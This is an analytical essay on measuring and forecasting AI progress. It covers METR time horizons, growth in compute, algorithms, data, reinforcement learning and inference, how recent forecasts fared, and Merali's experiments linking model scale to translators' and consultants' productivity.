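Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants the work in each interval to be right, so once models are good enough at that, better ones hardly matter to her. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and gains from every improvement. An economist who chooses a measure is therefore also judging what buyers value. Extrapolating from test scores, an economist could conclude that AI is near its limit, but could conclude the opposite by extrapolating from the task lengths of the same models.

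### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known unbounded measure. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

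A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Buyers often want a higher success rate. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, the formula above would give the same model a horizon of about 9 hours at 80 per cent success and only 23 minutes at 99 per cent. The risk is not so uniform in real tasks, but the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate used to define it.

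The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and it had estimated, rather than measured, how long many of them take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the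 reanalysis could not test.

How far the trend extends beyond software is less clear. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI in its November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

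*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap must come from differences between the tasks, since work inside a company is messier than a test with a clear answer. But economic projections are about messy work, so a 27-hour horizon does not show that AI can take over an ordinary job of that length.

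### Why a trend in time is not a law in compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute regardless of the year, while METR's trend relates task length to a model's release date. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed between releases, including compute, algorithms, data, reinforcement learning and the software that lets models use tools.

How the time horizon scales with effective compute cannot be determined from METR's graph alone, because many different laws could produce the same trend. Suppose the horizon grows as effective compute to the power γ, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The horizon then grows by a factor of g^γ each year. The observed tenfold annual growth fits a γ of 1 if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a γ of 0.5 if it grows a hundredfold.

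The difference matters when input growth changes. If γ is 1 and yearly growth in effective compute drops from tenfold to threefold, the doubling time of the horizon rises from 3.6 months to about 7.5, even though the underlying law is the same. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend by calendar date is assuming that developers will keep increasing their inputs at the recent pace.

A rough calculation also suggests that larger pretraining runs alone cannot explain the trend. If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, and halving the error takes 90 times the compute, then doubling the horizon also takes 90 times the compute. Doing that every 3.6 months would require compute to grow about three-million-fold a year, far faster than any developer's budget grows. With the refitted exponent, the figure is about 400,000-fold, which is still implausible. Either other improvements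 account for most of the trend, or errors on long tasks fall much faster than the average loss on text. The latter could happen if models notice and correct their own mistakes, since one failed step would no longer ruin the task.

### How recent forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress.

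| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
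| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI researchers did somewhat better on the whole, despite their answer on mathematics. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

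Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low test scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent equals a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may soon improve rapidly, which is the pattern that all-or-nothing scoring produces.

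Cotra had a similar experience with METR's measure. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be, because they all come from one short period in which progress accelerated. Anyone who expected the older trend to continue would have been wrong on nearly every question. The next forecasts could err in the other direction if the inputs grow more slowly.

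Forecasters predicted AI's effect on the wider economy more accurately than its capabilities. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and so far there has been none. These forecasts have held even though their capability forecasts were off by years on some tests, which suggests that a faster rise in test scores does not translate directly into faster economic growth.

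## Trends in compute, algorithms, data and post-training

Test scores and time horizons rose while developers were increasing several inputs at once, of which training compute is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times. Earlier estimates were four to five times a year. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by July 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla. Under the two fits to DeepMind's runs, fivefold growth in compute alone would cut the reducible loss by 22 to 25 per cent a year.

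### What pays for the compute

Most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

The money for compute comes from customers and investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. After studying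 Anthropic's finances, Hutcheson (2026) judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first thing to slow this growth.

The supply of chips may slow the growth of leading developers' computing power. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can outpace that for a while because other firms use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. But if a developer's purchases grew fivefold a year while the market grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, rising from a tenth of the market to all of it in a little over three years. After that, the developer could grow only as fast as the industry, which already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

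Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the length of leading training runs has also grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that point, a developer would probably do better to start later, with newer chips and methods. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

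### From algorithmic progress to effective compute

Researchers calculate effective compute by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain. This gain is the compute an old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual source for the gain from better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, fitting a version of DeepMind's loss formula in which parameters and tokens become more effective by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the period.

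Forecasters then multiply the growth rates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in a decade. The report also cites a later estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger.

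The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones, so some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of points. Others, including the one by Ho's team, assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

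### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying the factors together assumes that an innovation is worth the same at every level of compute. Suppose the reducible loss under the old method is k × C^(−α). One innovation might multiply compute by a constant m, while another raises the exponent from α to α′:

k × (mC)^(−α): the gain is m, whatever C is

k′ × C^(−α′) = k × (gain × C)^(−α): the gain is (k/k′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

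On log-log axes, the constant multiplier shifts the line sideways and the new exponent changes its slope. If α′ is 40 per cent larger than α, the gain grows as C^0.4, or 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Someone who measured the gain each year while compute was growing would therefore record steady algorithmic progress, even if no one had improved the algorithms since the first change.

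Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. OpenAI's 2020 experiments had suggested that the two designs' scaling curves had similar slopes. Removing several post-2017 refinements from the Transformer made it slightly worse but hardly changed the slope of its curve. The smaller improvements also overlapped. At small scale, multiplying their separate gains by the gain from replacing the LSTM predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

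The team then extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Estimated gain | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer that divides compute as OpenAI advised | 352 | Yes |
| From OpenAI's division of compute to DeepMind's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Later refinements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

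On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. On this evidence, *From AGI to ASI* is wrong about pretraining when it attributes algorithmic progress mainly to many small improvements. Ho's team found a total 6.5 times as large. Better data and tokenisers, which Gundlach's team did not test, may account for some of the difference.

The main weakness is that the figures for 2023 extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than on scaling LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the exponents was 25 per cent larger or smaller.

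The paper may understate the dependence on scale because it counts mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains that increase with compute, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, Forethought also calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the improvement in the slower case comes from the invention of the Transformer.

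The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same algorithm, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63 per cent a year. If the gain from mixture of experts is constant, the same models stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the measured growth is zero. A growth rate for algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the forecaster states the baseline.

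### How large the bias is

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that algorithmic gains that appear only when compute grows inflate measured progress, but thinks the effect is usually small. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, and such gains should not count towards that.

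In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of 3.3. To remove the bias caused by the increase in compute, it should train a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP and find out how much compute the old ones need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5. The difference is modest because compute only tripled. A comparison of today's models with those of 2012 includes the effect of a much larger increase in compute.

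Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress from one model to the next, and he asks them to publish data that would show whether they do. If he is right, the companies' internal figures are only slightly too high. The published estimates, which outside forecasters use, would still be biased because most of them cover long periods. Even a small yearly bias compounds. Using a yearly growth factor of 3.3 instead of 2.5 for ten years would overstate effective compute by a factor of about 16.

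Compute may also limit which innovations researchers find. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concluded that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. An idea that helps only at 10²⁵ FLOP would show no benefit to a team limited to 10²⁰. Slower growth in compute would then probably slow algorithmic progress too, and a projection that treats the two as independent would leave this out.

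### The price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and seven- to tenfold for games.

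Roodman and Bye measured the price customers pay to use a model. This is easy to confuse with algorithmic progress in training, which concerns the compute needed to create a model. A developer can lower the price with newer chips, better serving software or a thinner profit margin, without improving any training method. Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions, since training a small model for much longer uses more compute but makes each answer cheaper.

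Other estimates suggest that technical progress explains only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at five- to tenfold a year. Genewein's team estimates that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together lower the underlying compute cost at least fourfold a year. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* warns that any part of the decline due to competition will end once prices reach the competitive level. The timing of the decline fits a role for competition. The price of achieving a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter when the score is new, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up.

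Long projections depend heavily on the assumed rate of cost decline. AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years if costs fell fourfold a year, and less than one cent if they fell 13-fold. Neither figure applies to the best model available at the time, which may cost more to run than its predecessor.

### How much text is left

Compute-optimal training needs more text as compute grows. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted for quality and allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

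The refitted DeepMind formula gives a similar date. An ordinary Transformer trained compute-optimally on 300 trillion tokens would have about 22 trillion parameters and need 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a level that training compute would reach in less than three years if it grew fivefold a year.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how far repetition can stretch the supply, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens and varied how often the text repeated. Their formula for the value of repeated text is

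D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The fitted R* is about 15.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. It is equivalent to 3.7 times the data, which by the refitted formula supports about 15 times the compute. At the current growth rate of compute, that postpones the data shortage by less than two years. After 40 passes over the text, more repetition adds almost nothing.

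Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance using 3 per cent of its training compute. Followers can therefore catch up with little compute, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that rare content gradually disappears when each generation of models learns only from the output of the previous one. Synthetic data is most promising in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and discard wrong ones.

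Choosing better text may have mattered more than using more of it. According to the same Epoch AI essay, most of what researchers call algorithmic progress could plausibly be better data. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found a tenfold gain in efficiency from a carefully built dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Gains from data can also reverse at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering out poor text helped small training runs but hurt once compute was large enough.

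### Small models trained for longer

The Chinchilla recipe minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. A company that expects heavy use of its model also has to pay for inference, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so it may save money by training a model smaller than the compute-optimal one on more text. The three models in this table differ in size and amount of training text, but the refitted formula gives them the same predicted loss, 1.97 nats.

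| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 1,700 | 5.3 | 0.25 |

Halving the model's parameter count adds about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to training and saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token in use, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after about 2.6 trillion tokens. Halving it again adds far more training compute, because the size term now makes up most of the reducible loss and training on more text reduces only the remainder. According to the formula, no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could reach this loss, however much text it was trained on.

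Meta trained all the main Llama 3 models on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens. That is fewer than 40 tokens per parameter for the model with 405 billion parameters, and nearly 1,900 for the one with 8 billion. Training compute is a poor guide to the capability of a model like the smaller one, because a larger model trained on fewer tokens could have reached the same loss with much less compute. Training on more tokens than is compute-optimal also uses up the available text sooner.

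### Reinforcement learning

The original scaling laws stop at the end of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a comparable law for reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems that a model solved:

P = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

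P₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of compute at which the share solved is halfway between P₀ and A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 40 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 1. It solves 50 per cent of the problems when C equals M, 58.2 per cent with ten times that compute and 59.8 per cent with a hundred times. Under a power law with no floor, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the error by the same percentage.

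The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so pretraining scale still matters when models are trained with reinforcement learning. The ceiling is specific to one model, training method and kind of problem, and the share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so a flattening curve doesn't show that the model's usefulness has stopped growing.

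The compute used for reinforcement learning can also grow very quickly for a time. If a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, multiplying the second amount by 100 only doubles the total. But another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the recent acceleration in AI progress may therefore come from expanding reinforcement learning while it was a small share of total compute, which developers cannot repeat. There isn't enough public information about their reinforcement-learning budgets to tell how much.

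### Spending more on each answer

A trained model can also do better by using more compute per question, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly attempt real software repairs, and counted a repair as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in inference compute. Such gains are useful only if the correct attempt can be identified. Automatic tests can do this for software, but much office work has no equivalent check.

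Models trained to reason at length determine how the extra compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. Reinforcement learning seems to need more compute than inference for the same improvement. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. But training is a one-off cost, so it can still be the better investment for a model with many users.

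An economic projection cannot treat AI as having a single level of capability in a given year. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, then within about a year an answer that needs ten times the usual compute will cost less than an ordinary answer does today. Some abilities will therefore exist for a while before they are cheap enough to replace anyone's work.

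### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments and gets harder as algorithms improve. Under steady growth, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the result is

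growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for one per cent more effective compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

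To check this, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because algorithms hardly varied within each family. A single value of γ, about 0.45, fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.95 after a correction for models trained past the compute-optimal point. At that value, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, while halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times as much. Success on long tasks therefore appears to improve much faster with compute than text prediction does. However, most of the horizons in this comparison were inferred from other benchmarks, and the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

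The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | If the 2019–2025 trend continued | With slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | – | 7 years later than on trend |
| One-week tasks at 50% success | – | 2 years later than on trend |
| The same, if returns to compute diminish | – | 7 years later than on trend |

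Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The last row uses a version of the model in which γ declines as compute grows, as the flattening in the two families might suggest. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model assumes that compute, never research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips.

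The same framework estimates algorithmic progress, including post-training, at a factor of about 3.5 a year. The 95 per cent interval, from about 2 to 37, is too wide to favour either of the rates that Genewein's team discusses.

The assumption of constant proportions has since become harder to reconcile with the data. The forecast started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as OpenAI's research compute. The horizon now grows about tenfold a year. Research compute would have to grow equally fast to keep the proportion constant, but spending growth of three to four times a year combined with cheaper chips gives only 4.5 to 6 times. Reinforcement learning, better data, help from AI systems in research or a change in METR's tasks could explain the difference. The dates in the table are probably too late for both paths. A slowdown in compute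 could still delay the milestones, but a model fitted to the years before 2025 can't reliably predict how long the delay would be.

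## Experiments on how model scale changes professional work

OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A better model is worth more to an employer only if it helps people do more or better work. Researchers can measure this by giving similar workers models trained with different amounts of compute and comparing their work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two such experiments. He measured the effect of training compute on productivity directly, so his results do not depend on any assumed link between loss, benchmark scores and useful work.

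### Translators in 2024

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators through the websites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate passages from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator first worked on one passage without help, to measure their skill, and then on five more, either with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Merali assigned the models at random. Each passage took about ten minutes, and three experienced translators graded every translation out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation that averaged at least six.

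Access to any of the models cut the average time per passage from 601 seconds to 414, or by 31 per cent. Grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the AI users, a tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time by 12.3 per cent, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1 per cent.

The 12.3 per cent comes from a straight-line fit to the time in seconds. A fit to the logarithm of the time, the form a power law requires, gives about 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 15.

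Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first passage saved 21.1 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. However, Merali appears to have divided both groups' time savings by the same average time. If the slower half also took longer over the later passages, the gap between the groups is smaller than these percentages suggest.

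The models covered only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute. Translation is also among the occupations most exposed to language models, so it is doubtful whether the results apply to other office work.

### Consultants, analysts and managers in 2025

A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), studied over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They had at least a year of experience and salaries above $40,000, and a screening survey excluded about 90 per cent of applicants. Merali randomly assigned each person either no AI or one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

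The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. They included work such as interpreting the results of a statistical test, evaluating contracts with suppliers and preparing slides. Professionals with more than five years of experience graded the work out of seven. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable submission, or $30 if it received a grade of five or more.

Merali reports that people with AI scored about 0.6 points higher than the control group and earned 81 per cent more per minute before bonuses, or 146 per cent more with bonuses.

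The 81 per cent figure probably overstates the gain. Without statistical adjustments, the control group earned 98 cents a minute and AI users earned $1.47, or 50 per cent more. Merali gets 81 per cent by adjusting the gain for profession and task, then dividing it by the regression's constant of 69 cents. That constant probably describes one reference task rather than the whole control group.

Average time per task fell much less than earnings per minute rose. AI users finished about 100 seconds sooner than the control group, which took nearly 27 minutes. The difference was 143 seconds after adjustment, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earnings per minute rose more because pay per task was fixed, which gives very quick submissions a large weight in the average. If two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, both earn 60 cents a minute. If one takes five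 minutes and the other 45, the average time is unchanged, but average earnings are $1.67 a minute. The choice of measure also affects Merali's projection of 20 per cent higher US productivity, which is based on the 81 per cent figure.

### A year of progress and a tenfold increase in compute

Merali's main result is that participants took 8 per cent less time for each year later that a model was released, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 15 per cent. The p-value is about 0.04, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 4 per cent of the time if there were no real trend.

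This estimate compares people with and without AI, as well as older and newer models. Merali treated participants without AI, who supplied about a third of the submissions, as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so any benefit from having AI at all makes the trend steeper. For example, a third of participants might have no AI, a third a model released 12 months after ChatGPT, and a third one released 28 months after it. If both models save 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation shows time falling by about 4 per cent a year, even though the newer model saves no more time than the older one.

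The estimate for compute avoids this problem because it uses only the 316 submissions from AI users. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time, a scaling exponent of about 0.026. But the p-value is about 0.31, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 per cent less time to 6 per cent more. For the same increase in compute, analysts and managers each took about 9 per cent less time and consultants took 6 per cent more, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between professions.

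The public registration for the translator experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), lists compute as the main test. In May 2025 Merali registered another trial, apparently the second experiment. Its public entry also lists compute as the main test and does not mention release dates. Merali planned to test 16 models with 250 people in five professions, but the finished study had 13 models and twice as many people in three professions. The full analysis plan is not public. Registration guards against choosing a test after seeing the results, so the weak result for compute deserves more attention than the stronger one for release dates.

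Merali also divides the yearly gain between compute and algorithms. In logarithms, the calculation is

total gain per year = 12 × 0.0069 = 0.083

gain from compute = log₁₀(6.1) × 0.0608 = 0.048

remainder = 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

Here 0.0069 is the fall in log time per month of model progress, 0.0608 is the fall per tenfold increase in compute, and 6.1 is the yearly growth factor of training compute in the sample. Merali attributes the remainder to algorithmic progress and reports shares of 56 per cent for compute and 44 per cent for algorithms. The printed figures give 58 and 42 per cent, which also appear in the paper's discussion.

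The 56/44 split is not a usable estimate of what drives productivity gains. One share is what remains after subtracting the compute estimate from the total, so it absorbs the errors in both, which are large. The total includes people without AI, while the compute estimate leaves them out. The compute estimate also does not hold the release date fixed. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so part of the apparent effect of compute may come from better algorithms. Even without these problems, the 95 per cent interval for compute would allow its share to be anything from below zero to well over 100 per cent.

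### What thirteen models can establish

Merali assigned models at random, so a reliable difference in speed between people with two different models would show that the model caused it, but not which property of the model was responsible. A model trained with more compute usually also came out later, often from a different developer, with different training data and post-training. Training compute also does not include the inference compute that reasoning models use on each answer. Thirteen models are too few to separate these influences.

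The published intervals for the second experiment are probably too narrow as well, because they treat every submission as separate evidence about compute. If one model suits the tasks for a reason unrelated to compute, such as a clearer writing style, everyone who uses it will benefit. The experiment therefore has closer to 13 observations than 316 for estimating how compute affects work. A cleaner test would use several model sizes from one family, as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons.

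The two experiments give similar estimates for time but different ones for quality. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in training compute, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | −9% (−15 to −2) | −6% (−16 to +6) |
| Grade out of seven | +0.25 (+0.19 to +0.31) | −0.03 (−0.33 to +0.27) |

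The second grade estimate covers only analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools.

### Better models without better work

For those analytical tasks, Merali also collected answers from 11 models working alone and graded them by the same standard as the human work. A tenfold increase in compute raised a model's grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had.

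The weaker models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so their users improved on the models' output. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6, and their users handed in worse work than the models would have produced alone. Many of these users could probably have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

There is only limited evidence that the line is completely flat. The interval excludes a gain of half a point per tenfold increase in compute, but it narrowly includes the quarter point that translators gained. Users' results fairly clearly improved less than the models' own results, though they may have improved somewhat.

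Models have continued to improve at unaided business work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 questions based on business cases. The average score rose from 63.9 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. On a stricter measure that gives credit only for complete answers, it rose from 13.2 to 47.6 per cent. If Merali's pattern still holds, little of this improvement would appear in work that a person revises before handing it in.

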